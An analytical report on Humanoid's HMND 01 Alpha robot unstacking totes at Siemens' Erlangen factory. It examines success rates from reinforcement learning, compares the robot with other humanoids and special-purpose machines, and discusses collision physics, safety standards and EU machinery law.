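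The prediction assumes that the two curves will stay close. They may well do that while the robot is making common mistakes, such as lifting before its grippers have closed, because a simulation can reproduce these. At a 99 percent success rate, more of the remaining failures are likely to have unusual causes, such as a cracked handle or a tote that sticks to the table. A simulation includes such problems only if engineers have thought of them. Humanoid says that contact between grippers and objects is hard to simulate accurately, and gives this as a reason for training on real robots.

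Progress may also slow because failures become rare. At 12.8 seconds per attempt, a robot can make at most about 27,000 attempts in four days. About 270 of those fail at a 99 percent success rate, but only 27 at 99.9 percent. If the robot needs a fixed number of failures to learn from, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as long as the one before.

Using more robots would shorten the wait. Humanoid plans to let robots keep learning in customers' factories, where the software would treat each intervention by a supervisor as a failure to avoid. This could work well for totes, since a fleet would eventually come across cracked handles too, but the failures the robots learned from would happen on the customer's production line.

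No test can prove that a robot never fails, and confirming even a 99.9 percent success rate takes a long one. If a robot makes *n* attempts without a failure, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Humanoid would therefore need about 3,000 consecutive successes, which would take about 50 hours at the Erlangen pace.

The essay *Bigger Brains Need Better Senses* takes Humanoid's results seriously, though it notes that only the company has published them. It raises a different objection, that a robot can't learn to avoid what its sensors don't detect. Cameras often miss the moment when an object starts to slip, and a wrist force sensor measures only the total load. On this view, practice will eventually stop helping unless robots also have touch sensors in their fingers.

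This is a good argument for soft or fragile objects, but a weaker one for totes. A tote is rigid and has a rim or handles, and if it slips, the cameras and wrist sensors will usually detect it soon afterwards. The robot can also learn to make the movements that led to a failed lift less often, without identifying why the lift failed. Even according to the essay, some tasks can be done without touch, and Humanoid's rise to 98.9 percent suggests that lifting totes is one of them, at least up to that success rate.

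### Results from other robots

Physical Intelligence, which has no part in Humanoid's work, reported similar gains seven months earlier. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Recap, which also begins with demonstrations and lets the robot practise, but handles the results differently. A second network estimates how many steps remain in the task, and the software uses this estimate to label each movement as better or worse than expected. The VLA then trains on all the movements, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is at work, the software always gives the VLA the "positive" label, so that it produces the better kind of movement.

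Recap more than doubled throughput for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates passed 90 percent on all the tasks except the varied laundry. In a stricter T-shirt test, which required the collar to face up, the success rate reached 97 percent after two rounds of 600 attempts. People still judged the attempts, reset the scenes and sometimes corrected the robot.

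These robots improved unevenly with practice. When they assembled cardboard boxes, their throughput fell after the first round of 960 attempts and doubled only after the second. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about extrapolating from one task. Its robots trained for the same amount of time on each of four tasks and reached 100, 95, 80 and 70 percent.

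Amin and colleagues also tried a version of PPO, the algorithm that Humanoid uses, and it did much worse than Recap. That result is weak evidence about KinetIQ Ascend, because they trained PPO on recorded attempts, while Humanoid keeps collecting new ones. But PPO does seem to need many attempts. In simulated tests in *Q-VGM* (2026), PPO needed 4.4 to 6.1 times as many as a newer method to reach 95 percent. Humanoid says that learning more from each attempt is now its main focus.

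The best evidence that training with more robots raises the success rate comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes training with up to 96 two-armed robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot. The robots shared their successful attempts, and the software used each failure to find the parts of those successes most worth practising. The average success rate on five tasks rose from 81.0 to 97.3 percent, measured on two robots that had not taken part in the training, with 120 attempts per task.

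The researchers used all 96 robots only for packing a phone and its accessories into a box, and they also trained smaller fleets on that task. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet meant more experience:

| Robots in training | Success at packing the phone |
|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 79.2% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With only eight robots, the result was worse than the starting model's. The success rate for screwing together a stool was only 93.3 percent with 32 robots. The 98.3 percent result is very good, but it comes from 118 successes in 120 attempts, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 94 to 99.5 percent, and that range doesn't include Humanoid's target.

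Other laboratories have had mixed results with Recap. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one round of Recap left the phone-packing robot at 75.0 percent, slightly below where it started. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Recap raised the average score on four long tasks from 0.68 to 0.77, while their own method reached 0.91 after about 60 hours of practice spread over 16 robots. Both groups had adapted Recap to test it against their own competing methods.

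Lei and colleagues achieved the highest success rate. Their robots completed all 1,000 attempts across eight tasks, including folding towels and boxes, after an average of about 12 hours of practice per task. This is the strongest evidence that robots trained this way need not stall at 90 or 95 percent. It doesn't prove a 99.9 percent success rate, because a robot that failed an average of three times in 1,000 attempts would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 in a row. The robots also used a separate small model for each task instead of a general VLA, and they did less well when conditions changed. For example, success at pushing a block into place fell to 80 percent when other objects were in the way.

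A robot with a high success rate can still break down. When AgiBot's 96 robots trained together, one of them had a fault every 22 minutes on average, or about once in 35 hours of work for each robot. At that rate, a robot that never dropped a tote would still stop about once every four or five shifts. One robot lost the connection to a sensor in its base and stopped for 13 minutes. After a crash, the software discarded the unfinished attempt, so the attempt didn't count as a failure.

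## How does the test compare with other robots at work in factories?

HMND 01 Alpha moved 60 totes an hour, roughly the same pace as the few similar robots whose makers have published enough data to calculate a speed. The main difference is how long the robots worked. The Erlangen trial lasted two weeks, while the American company Figure kept a walking robot at a BMW factory for 11 months. Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO.

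A dash in the table means that the companies have not published the figure.

| Robot and site | Task | Duration | Units moved | Units an hour | Success or interventions | Did the customer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMND 01 Alpha, Siemens, Erlangen | totes from stack to conveyor | 2 weeks | – | 60 | above 90% | – |
| Humanoid's earlier robot, Schaeffler, Erlangen | bearing rings from bin to table | – | – | – | – | – |
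| HMND 01 Alpha, Ford, Cologne | totes between workstations | 6 weeks with preparation | – | 83 | 97%, one hour uninterrupted | – |
| HMND 01 Alpha, Martur Fompak | boxes from pallet to trolley | January to February 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| HMND 01, Bosch, Bühl | boxes from conveyor to trolley | – | – | – | – | – |
| Figure 02, BMW, Spartanburg | metal parts from rack to welding fixture | 11 months | over 90,000 parts | about 72 (calculated) | only targets | – |
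| Digit, GXO, Flowery Branch | totes from mobile robots to conveyor | since late 2023 | over 100,000 totes | – | – | yes, rental |
| AEON, BMW, Leipzig | assembly, moving materials, batteries | tests in 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Six humanoids, Schaeffler, Taicang | assembling robot joints | since October 2026 | – | – | – | – |

Humanoid has called its first proofs of concept "commercial", which suggests that some customers paid for them, but no price for the Erlangen trial is public.

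### Humanoid's other trials

Humanoid also ran a separate trial in Erlangen with the bearing maker Schaeffler. The robot had to take metal bearing rings out of a cluttered bin, put them on a table for the next production step and move between stations. In October 2025 Humanoid announced that the results "fully met the established expectations", but it gave no speed or success rate. The robot was an older model than HMND 01 Alpha, and Humanoid described the setting as "near-production".

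Picking rings from a bin is harder than unstacking totes in one respect, because a ring can lie at any angle or under other rings. It is also closer to the core of Schaeffler's business. When HMND 01 Alpha demonstrated the task at the CES fair, Schaeffler's Andreas Zeug said that in a factory the table would lead to a ball-bearing assembly line, according to eWeek's *This Industrial Humanoid Robot Just Hit a Major Milestone This Month*.

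The trial at Martur Fompak, which makes car seats and interiors, was a better test than Erlangen of how the robot fits into a factory's software. HMND 01 Alpha moved boxes from a pallet to a trolley, and SAP's warehouse software sent it each task over the internet. Humanoid says this was the first time a customer's business software had controlled one of its robots in live production. There is no record of a similar connection at Erlangen. However, Humanoid published a speed and a success rate for Erlangen but not for Martur Fompak.

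SAP lists "400 daily production line feeds" in its account of the project. This could be the number of deliveries the factory needs or the number the robot made. One robot could make 400 deliveries in an eight-hour shift, since that is one every 72 seconds, which is slower than the Erlangen pace. But SAP doesn't say the robot made them, and the fivefold improvement it claims is for a future system.

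The task had also become simpler since the companies first announced the project, when Humanoid wanted to explore automating "complex seat-assembly processes". The trial it reported in March 2026 involved moving boxes.

In a trial at Ford, HMND 01 Alpha moved totes and also fetched a large, thin car body part from a shelf, holding it with both arms. Humanoid says it needed only one hour of data recorded on the robot to prepare its model for the Ford project. In another trial, at a Bosch site in Bühl, the robot handled boxes of five sizes arriving on several conveyors, according to Logistics Manager's *Bosch and Humanoid to scale robot production*. The boxes varied more than the totes at Erlangen, which came in two sizes, but Humanoid and Bosch have not published how often the robot failed.

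### Eleven months at BMW

Figure 02, a two-legged robot, had a job that required more precision at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds parts still while conventional robot arms weld them. The robot had two seconds to place parts within 5 millimetres of their target. A badly placed part can spoil a weld, while a worker can easily pick up a tote that is a few centimetres out of place.

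Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that its robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and handled more than 90,000 parts. The robot walked more than 200 miles, about 11 metres for each car. It ran for more than 1,250 hours, while ten eight-hour days at Erlangen would come to 80 hours.

Figure doesn't give an hourly rate, but its totals of 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours work out to 72 parts an hour. At three parts a cycle, that is one cycle every 150 seconds. The requirement was one every 84 seconds, or about 129 parts an hour, so the robot averaged about 56 percent of the required pace.

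This doesn't prove that the robot was too slow. It had to wait for the welding fixture's door to open, and the running time may include those waits and any stops elsewhere on the line. Both totals are also lower limits. But the calculation shows why the total number of parts can't replace a measured cycle time.

Figure also aimed to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles, with no interventions during a shift. It published these targets without the results, but it mentions "every intervention logged", so people presumably had to step in at least occasionally. For its success rate at Erlangen, Humanoid published a vague result but no target.

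During the long run at BMW, the forearm failed most often, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics and removed moving cables for its next model. The two-week test at Erlangen was probably too short to find such faults. It is more comparable to BMW's earlier, short trial in Spartanburg of the model used in the long run, which BMW Group described in 2024 as its first exploration of humanoid robots in production.

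### Digit's 100,000 totes

Digit's work at GXO is the closest match to the task at Erlangen. Small mobile robots bring totes to Digit, which lifts them onto a conveyor. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) reports that the robot has also stacked totes on the floor in another part of the site in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Because the totes come to it, Digit travels less than a robot that must carry each one from a stack. Digit also works in a protected area, while the robot at Erlangen delivered totes to a point where people collected them.

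GXO began piloting Agility's humanoid robot Digit in late 2023 and signed a multi-year rental contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Early on, TTNews' *GXO Logistics Testing Humanoid Robot at Georgia Facility* described Digit as "a little slow" at putting clothing on a conveyor belt. Agility has not published Digit's current speed.

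About 73 weeks passed between the rental contract and the announcement in November 2025 that the total had reached 100,000 totes. That is roughly 270 totes a day, assuming a five-day working week. One robot working at the Erlangen pace could move that many in four and a half hours.

Digit may have moved far more totes on some days and none on others, and Agility has not published how many robots shared the work. But the average is surprisingly low for a site that the industry treats as a model. GXO was still reporting "more than 100,000" totes a year later, so the total is also out of date and can't be used to measure progress in 2026.

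The strongest evidence for Digit is that customers pay for it and have come back. In *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*, Peachey (2026) reported in October that GXO was extending its use of the robots in the United States to two more sites, in North Carolina and Tennessee, where work should start in early 2027. A customer who extends a contract after more than two years has seen the robots fail as well as succeed, so its decision is more informative than a short list of targets met.

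However, Agility Robotics made only $1.8 million in sales in 2025 and had an operating loss of $140 million, according to the stock market filing cited by Crowe (2026) in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for its robots. Crowe attributes these hours to nine customer sites, while MoveTheNeedle.news attributes them to customer programmes and "operations", which might include Agility's own.

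### Many plans, few results

AEON, a robot from the Swedish measuring-technology company Hexagon, has two legs that end in wheels. It can roll on flat floors and, according to Hexagon, climb stairs. Freie Presse's *Humanoide Roboter bei BMW in Leipzig vorgestellt* (2026) reports that BMW showed journalists in June 2026 how it was teaching humanoid robots at its Leipzig plant, and that it planned to put them to work from the summer. In late July, Industriemagazin's *Humanoide Roboter* still described the work as tests, in assembly, material transport and high-voltage batteries. These tasks are more varied than the one at Erlangen, but BMW and Hexagon have published no comparable speed or success rate.

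Schaeffler has much bigger plans for AEON. Koetsier (2026), in *Hexagon Is Putting 1,000 Humanoid Robots In Schaeffler Factories*, reports that the company intends to use 1,000 of the robots across its factories worldwide by 2032. The title of his related podcast, *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, wrongly suggests that they will all work in one factory.

Schaeffler opened a factory in Taicang, China, in October 2026, where six humanoid robots help make joints for other robots. *Bei Schaeffler montieren Humanoide, was andere Roboter bewegt* (Hochwarth, 2026) lists sorting, assembling, inspecting, labelling and packing among their tasks. *Schaeffler opens Taicang factory integrating humanoid robot production and training* (Monika, 2026) adds press-fitting, which means forcing tightly fitting parts together. A photograph in Hochwarth's article shows a robot from the Chinese company ROKAE.

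This is the widest range of tasks at any of the sites compared here, but the tasks are spread over six robots, so the list doesn't show that any one robot can do them all. Schaeffler gains from the success of humanoids in two ways, because it also uses the site to train robots and sells components to the companies that make them. It has not published the line's output or the number of interventions.

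Siemens' *Industry Signals* (2026) reports that UBTech, one of the leading Chinese makers, aimed to build more than 10,000 industrial humanoids in 2026, with Siemens supplying design and manufacturing software. This production goal doesn't show how many robots customers use or how well they work. Building 10,000 would equal less than 2 percent of the 542,000 industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2024.

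### A person, a destacking machine or an arm on a vehicle?

Siemens could have a person clear the stack, install a machine that only separates totes, or put a conventional robot arm on a driverless vehicle. Neither Siemens nor Humanoid has published how fast any of these would work at the Erlangen station. The available comparisons of robots with people come from other jobs.

商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) reports that Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, reached 96 percent of the human benchmark in warehouse tests such as kitting (collecting the items that belong in one set). The percentage comes without an hourly rate or a count of interventions, so it may cover only the time when everything went well.

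People normally load BMW's welding fixture, and the required cycle of 84 seconds corresponds to 129 parts an hour. If workers keep up with the line, they load at least that many, while the robot averaged 72. But the parts and totes differ in weight and in how far they are moved, and the robot's average may include waiting time.

For moving totes, the distance to the conveyor matters most. Imagine a person who walks at 1.2 metres a second and needs six seconds in all to lift a tote and set it down. If the conveyor is *d* metres away, each round trip takes

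6 + 2*d*/1.2 seconds.

With the conveyor five metres away, the person would move a tote in just over 14 seconds, or about 250 an hour. The person would take as long as the robot at Erlangen only if the conveyor were 32 metres away. These numbers are invented. Nobody could keep up the faster pace all day, because with eight-kilogram totes it would mean lifting two tonnes an hour. If the aim is to spare people the lifting, a robot could therefore be much slower than a person and still be worth having.

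A fixed destacking machine avoids the walking. In a common design, the stack stands on a conveyor inside a frame. Clamps grip the second tote from the bottom and raise it with everything above. The conveyor carries the bottom tote away, and the clamps lower the rest for the next cycle. If each cycle took ten seconds, the machine would deliver 360 totes an hour, six times as many as HMND 01 Alpha. The ten seconds are an assumption, but the machine has far less to do than the robot, because it only moves the stack a few centimetres up and down, while the robot must find, grip and carry each tote.

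The machine needs a neat stack in exactly the right place, and somebody has to bring it there. It takes up floor space even when there is nothing to unstack. Two tote sizes need not be a problem if they differ only in height. If they differ in length or width, the clamps and guide rails have to adjust, which makes the machine more complicated.

A conventional arm on a driverless vehicle is much more similar to HMND 01 Alpha, which is a pair of arms on wheels. When a single arm grips a wide tote at the edge, the tote's whole weight twists the arm's wrist. Two arms can hold the tote at both ends and share the load. A single arm can also avoid the problem by using a special gripper that reaches over or under the tote.

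The vehicle also has the advantage of being able to carry several totes at once. If it drove at one metre a second to a conveyor five metres away, and the arm took 15 seconds to pick up each tote and 15 to put it down, it would move 90 totes an hour carrying one per trip and about 110 carrying four. Carrying four at a time would save much more time on a longer route. This is only an estimate, and the arm would still need cameras and software to cope with a crooked stack.

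### One robot for many jobs?

Makers of humanoids rarely claim that their robots outperform specialised machines at the tasks those machines were built for. Agility concedes that robot arms and mobile robots are highly effective at single, specialised tasks, but argues that one humanoid can do several unrelated tasks in the same building without the owner having to rebuild the workplace. Siemens also considers this necessary for robots to relieve labour shortages.

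Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, said in *GXO CEO* (Brady, 2026) that a quarter of warehouse staff leave each year and that the company can't find enough workers. He wants a robot strong enough to unload a truck and dexterous enough to sort lipstick. In August, GXO was piloting legged and wheeled humanoids from five makers.

The best economic argument concerns jobs that don't keep a machine busy. In their joint analysis of the bearing-ring task, Humanoid and Schaeffler concluded that conventional arms would stand idle too often and bring too little return. They published no numbers, but the idea is easy to illustrate. Suppose a production machine needs someone to feed it for 12 minutes in every hour. A fixed arm beside it works a fifth of the time. A mobile robot that takes *w* minutes over the feeding and *m* minutes to reach the next machine can serve *k* machines if

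*k*(*w* + *m*) ≤ 60.

If a robot spends 12 minutes feeding each machine and three minutes driving, it can look after four machines and replace four fixed arms. If it works at half the speed of a fixed arm, feeding takes 24 minutes and it can look after only two, so a slow general-purpose robot can quickly lose the advantage of being mobile.

By the same calculation, the robot does worse when one task is large. If the Erlangen conveyor needs 480 totes per shift, HMND 01 Alpha would need all eight hours to move them, while the imagined destacking machine would finish in 80 minutes. If the conveyor needs only 40 totes, the robot would finish in 40 minutes and could move on to other work, while the machine would stand idle for almost the whole shift. Siemens has not published how many totes the station handles, so it is impossible to tell which case is closer.

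According to Koetsier, Hexagon's Arnaud Robert thinks of the robots as a fleet that a factory can move to wherever it needs them. If an inspector's illness holds up production, for example, 50 AEONs could in theory take over the inspections. The factory would need 50 robots that can already inspect the product and aren't needed more urgently elsewhere, and keeping that much spare capacity costs money.

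Buyers' expectations of humanoids also don't match the jobs they want them to do. Fraunhofer IPA's *Humanoid robots* concludes from a survey that the robots must be more flexible than other automation to be profitable. Yet the 113 respondents to the question about uses mostly named simple jobs, such as transporting materials, picking orders and loading machines. Agility Robotics likewise told the US Senate that its customers had "repetitive material handling tasks" in common. Specialized machines are best suited to these jobs, provided there is enough of the same work.

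Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that "we've never set out to build a machine that looks like a person", TTNews reported in June 2026. Digit's bird-like legs are meant to suit its work, and its hands resemble grippers or claws. The next model, Digit 5, will have more human-like legs to help it lift heavy objects from low positions, and interchangeable grippers and tools for a wider range of jobs, according to MoveTheNeedle.news.

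Under its latest plan, GXO could rent up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years, but only if the robots first meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The trials that will decide this start in 2027 and cover several kinds of picking, packing, sorting and tote handling. 商傳媒 reported that Kelleher has acknowledged that humanoids have not yet produced a clear return on investment.

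A special-purpose machine is therefore the better choice for a steady stream of similar totes that arrive in the same place. A general-purpose robot could compete where several small jobs are spread around a building, the products change often, or there is no room for fixed equipment. It also has to switch between jobs quickly, because a factory whose work changes every few days gains little from a robot that engineers need weeks to prepare for each new task.

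### Did Erlangen test generality?

At Erlangen the robot had to handle two tote sizes and a shrinking stack, but it didn't have to switch between unstacking totes and other tasks, such as feeding a machine. The companies haven't reported testing it on a type of tote it wasn't trained on. A destacking machine with adjustable clamps might have handled the same two sizes.

Humanoid's trials taken together are better evidence of generality. With similar hardware and the same approach to training, the company's robots have handled rings, totes, boxes and a car body part. This suggests that Humanoid can adapt its system to a new job much more easily than an engineer can convert a destacking machine to another. But the robot moved containers in four of the five trials, and Humanoid first prepared for at least four of the five on its own premises.

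The Ford project came closest to testing one robot on different jobs, since HMND 01 Alpha handled both totes and sheet metal there. Humanoid did not report how long it took to switch between the two, or whether the robot ever did both on the same day.

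## Can the robot work safely beside people?

A wheeled robot like HMND 01 Alpha can probably work safely near people if it slows down for them and if certified hardware, separate from its AI, can stop it. Neither Humanoid nor Siemens has said publicly whether the robot at Erlangen had such hardware, or how close workers came to the robot.

### How could it hurt someone?

A robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. At its top speed of 2 metres a second, the 300-kilogram robot carries 600 joules. At 0.5 metres a second it carries 37.5 joules, a sixteenth as much, so driving slowly makes a collision far less dangerous.

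Driving slowly does not reduce the danger from a dropped tote. A 15-kilogram tote that falls from 1.5 metres lands with about 220 joules of energy, almost six times that of the whole robot moving at its slower speed. According to humanoid.guide, Humanoid's next version should lift 20 kilograms, and a load that heavy would land with about 290 joules from the same height.

The robot can also crush someone even at low speed. A hand can get caught between the tote and the conveyor, or between a robot arm and the load, and the base can pin a person against a rack. A body hit in open space can move away, but a trapped hand stays under pressure for as long as the motors push.

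A 2.2-metre robot that tips over could hit someone standing two metres away. Assuming its centre of gravity dropped by 60 centimetres, the fall would release almost 1,800 joules, three times the robot's kinetic energy at top speed. The robot is unlikely to tip over on four wheels and a flat floor, but braking hard with a raised load makes it more likely.

### What happens when the power goes off?

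An emergency stop on a factory machine usually ends by cutting the power. On a wheeled robot, springs can then close the brakes and hold the robot in place. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance, so when the power goes off it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) names this as one of the basic engineering problems of humanoids.

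Synapticon sells safety controls for robots. Its paper *Safety for Humanoid Robots* proposes keeping people out of a "fall zone" around the robot and actively stabilising it even after a power failure. To stabilise the robot, the balancing system must keep working in an emergency, which is much harder to guarantee than a closed brake.

Cutting the power can be dangerous even on a wheeled robot. Arms without brakes sink when the power goes off, and a gripper may drop its tote. Locking the wheels at full speed could also tip the robot. Engineers therefore often program a controlled stop, in which the robot brakes steadily and cuts the power only after it has stopped. Humanoid has not published how HMND 01 Alpha stops.

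### Keeping a distance

One way to protect people is to make sure that the robot always stops before it reaches them. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops when that distance becomes too short. The minimum distance is roughly

*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*t*<sub>r</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*t*<sub>r</sub> + *b* + *c*.

Here *v*<sub>h</sub> is the person's walking speed, *v*<sub>r</sub> the robot's speed, *t*<sub>r</sub> the system's reaction time, *t*<sub>s</sub> the robot's braking time, *b* its braking distance and *c* an allowance for measurement errors. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the person keeps walking towards the robot until the robot stops.

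Safety engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. Suppose the system reacts in 0.2 seconds, the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the safety margin is 20 centimetres. At top speed, the robot must start to brake when a person is 3.5 metres away. At 0.5 metres a second, 1.1 metres is enough. The distance is measured from the nearest part of the robot, so the boundary extends further from its body when it holds a tote with outstretched arms.

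A robot that delivers totes to people would spend much of its time inside the larger distance, so it would have to drive slowly near the pickup point. It might still manage the published 60 moves an hour. With the conveyor five metres from the stack, driving there and back at 0.5 metres a second takes 20 seconds, which could fit into a one-minute move. The published rate therefore doesn't show whether the robot drove slowly at Erlangen.

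The robot's sensors must detect people reliably. Driverless vehicles commonly use certified laser scanners near the floor, which detect legs but can miss someone leaning over the conveyor. Humanoid's product page doesn't list a safety scanner, but its list of sensors is short, so the robot may have one anyway.

### Limiting force and speed

Robotics executive Melonee Wise points out in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that mobile robots stay safe by avoiding contact, but a humanoid has to make contact to be useful, so keeping a distance won't always work. Humanoid's founder, Artem Sokolov, told Wessling that wheeled robots build on "well-understood" safety principles for mobile robots. Those principles cover the robot's driving, but not its two arms setting down a tote beside somebody's hands.

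The alternative is to allow contact but keep it gentle enough not to injure anyone. ISO, the international standards body, set limits for each part of the body in a document called ISO/TS 15066. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons of lasting pressure, or 280 in a brief collision. The document estimates the force of a brief collision as

*F* = *v* √(*k* *m*),

where *v* is the speed of the impact and *k* the stiffness of the body part, 25,000 newtons per metre for the chest. The mass *m* combines the robot's moving mass *m*<sub>r</sub> with the 40 kilograms assumed for the chest:

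*m* = 1 / (1/*m*<sub>r</sub> + 1/40).

If HMND 01 Alpha hits a person's chest with its full mass of 300 kilograms, *m* is about 35 kilograms, and the force exceeds the limit at any speed above 0.3 metres a second. At 0.5 metres a second, the robot has only 37.5 joules of kinetic energy but could still hit too hard, with a force of about 470 newtons. An arm with an effective mass of 15 kilograms could move at just over 0.5 metres a second without exceeding the limit. These speeds can be higher if the point of contact is padded, but must be lower if the person could be hit by the hard corner of a tote.

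Scharf reports that Fraunhofer IPA measured a blow of more than 500 newtons from another robot, the Unitree G1, which exceeded pain thresholds. Nobody has published a collision test of HMND 01 Alpha. Its arms give way when they meet an unexpected force, which should soften a blow, but Humanoid has not said that this function is certified to protect people.

### Why does the AI need a separate safety system?

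Safety controls must meet much stricter requirements than the software that moves totes. ISO 13849, a general standard for machine controls, sorts safety controls into performance levels. At level d, a common requirement for robots, a control must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Even at Humanoid's target of 99.9 percent success, a robot that moves 60 totes an hour would fail about once every 17 hours. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, but the control model could reach level d without help only if no more than one in 60,000 were dangerous. Testing can't establish this either, because one robot would have to run for about three million hours, or some 340 years, without a dangerous failure.

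Engineers can certify conventional safety software without such a test by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A neural network with 3 billion parameters has no line of code that stops the arm when a hand is under the tote. It may have learned to do so from examples, but nobody can tell from its parameters when it will fail. Humanoid wants its robots to keep learning in customers' factories, but retraining changes the parameters, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

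The usual approach is to make safety independent of the AI model. A separate controller has its own sensors and connection to the motors. The AI can request any movement, but the controller intervenes when the robot moves too fast or gets too close to a person. The controller often has two channels that check each other, and it stops the robot if their results differ. An inspector then has to understand only the controller, which is simpler than the model. All About Industries' *When Machines Become Human* describes Synapticon's Positron, a product built on this separation that complies with ISO 13849 and the related standard IEC 61508.

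An independent controller can limit how fast an arm moves, but it may not detect that a tote sits badly in the grippers. If it uses a neural network to recognise people, the certification problem applies to it as well. Nvidia is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for using AI in safety functions, and offers its own robot safety system, Halos. There is no evidence that Humanoid used Halos at Erlangen. *AI Safe Human Robot*, a project at the German university RPTU, is developing a certification procedure for humanoids run by VLAs. It relies on "safety assurance cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use.

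Frequent stops would also reduce output. *Beyond the Collision*, a supplier's article in Machine Design, argues that robots should assess the situation and slow down, reroute or pause instead of always making a full emergency stop. This makes sense as long as the robot also keeps its certified stop. Without it, safety would again depend on software that is hard to certify.

### Which standards apply?

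HMND 01 Alpha falls between standards because it is both a vehicle and a pair of arms.

| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 | Relevance to HMND 01 Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | industrial robots and their installation | 2025 edition | arms and grippers |
| ISO 3691-4 | driverless industrial trucks | in use | a model for the base |
| ISO 26058-1 | other industrial mobile robots | working draft | probably the base |
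| ISO 25785-1 | robots that must balance | unfinished draft | none while it stands on four wheels |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopted the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. The American standard R15.08 covers mobile robots with arms, but in Europe a manufacturer has to combine the rules for vehicles and arms and then assess the hazards that neither set covers, such as an arm swinging out while the base turns.

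Safety standards have a bigger gap for two-legged robots. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, concluded that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. ISO 25785-1 is meant to close this gap for industrial sites. It covers robots that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee draft, an early stage with another round of comments and voting to come, and it was still in development in December. A second part, about installing such robots, will follow.

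Manufacturers cannot certify robots against the May 2025 working draft, which Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785-1* calls a "landmark standard". Sotirios Stasinopoulos, Humanoid's chief product officer, expects standards for legged robots in late 2027 or early 2028. Until then, wheeled robots, which are also more stable, have a clear advantage in certification.

### What does European law require?

Safety standards are voluntary, but robots must still comply with EU machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, so the Erlangen trial took place under the directive. Some older texts give 14 January, but IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the EU corrected the date within days of publication.

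For most machines, the manufacturer checks compliance itself and then applies the CE mark. But the new regulation requires an outside assessment when a safety function depends on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". That gives Humanoid another reason to keep its learning software out of the safety system.

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements, but the EU changed this in July 2026. The main technical requirements for high-risk AI will now apply to machinery through the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks. The European Commission must add them to the regulation, in a form that reflects the AI Act, so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

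The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the term "safety component". According to its introduction, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant only to automate tasks or improve performance doesn't count. On this reading, a network that detects people and stops the robot is a safety component, while the VLA that lifts totes probably isn't, even though its mistakes could hurt someone.

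Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the removal of machinery from the AI Act's main list, because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical guards. The objection is strongest until August 2028, while the Machinery Regulation has only some rules for AI and not the fuller set that reflects the AI Act. But its general safety requirements will still apply, and a robot that injures people doesn't meet them just because its AI falls outside a definition. Whether workers end up with less protection depends on the rules the Commission writes.

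### What is known about safety at Erlangen?

Humanoid wrote in January that the robot placed totes at a pickup point "for human operators", and Siemens used similar words in April. Neither company described fences, speed limits, safety sensors, supervisors or certification. The operators may have stood beside the robot or collected each tote after the robot had driven away. If the totes went onto a moving belt, the belt could also have carried them out of the robot's area.

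The press coverage doesn't establish whether the robot can work safely beside people. The photo caption in *Siemens Tests Humanoid Robots in Industrial Logistics* (Moore, 2026) describes the robot at work in a Siemens factory but mentions no safety arrangements. Even a photograph without a fence would prove little, because there might be a fence outside the frame, or a laser scanner might be used instead. Min presented the trial as a step towards people and machines working alongside each other, but didn't describe any protection either. There is no good evidence on whether the robot worked behind fences.

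German law requires employers to assess the risks before staff work with a new machine, so Siemens should have a written assessment. Publishing it would answer most of these questions and show what happened when the robot got stuck. A person who walks over to free a tote comes closer to the arms than one who waits at the conveyor, so an unreliable robot is more dangerous even if every movement is gentle.

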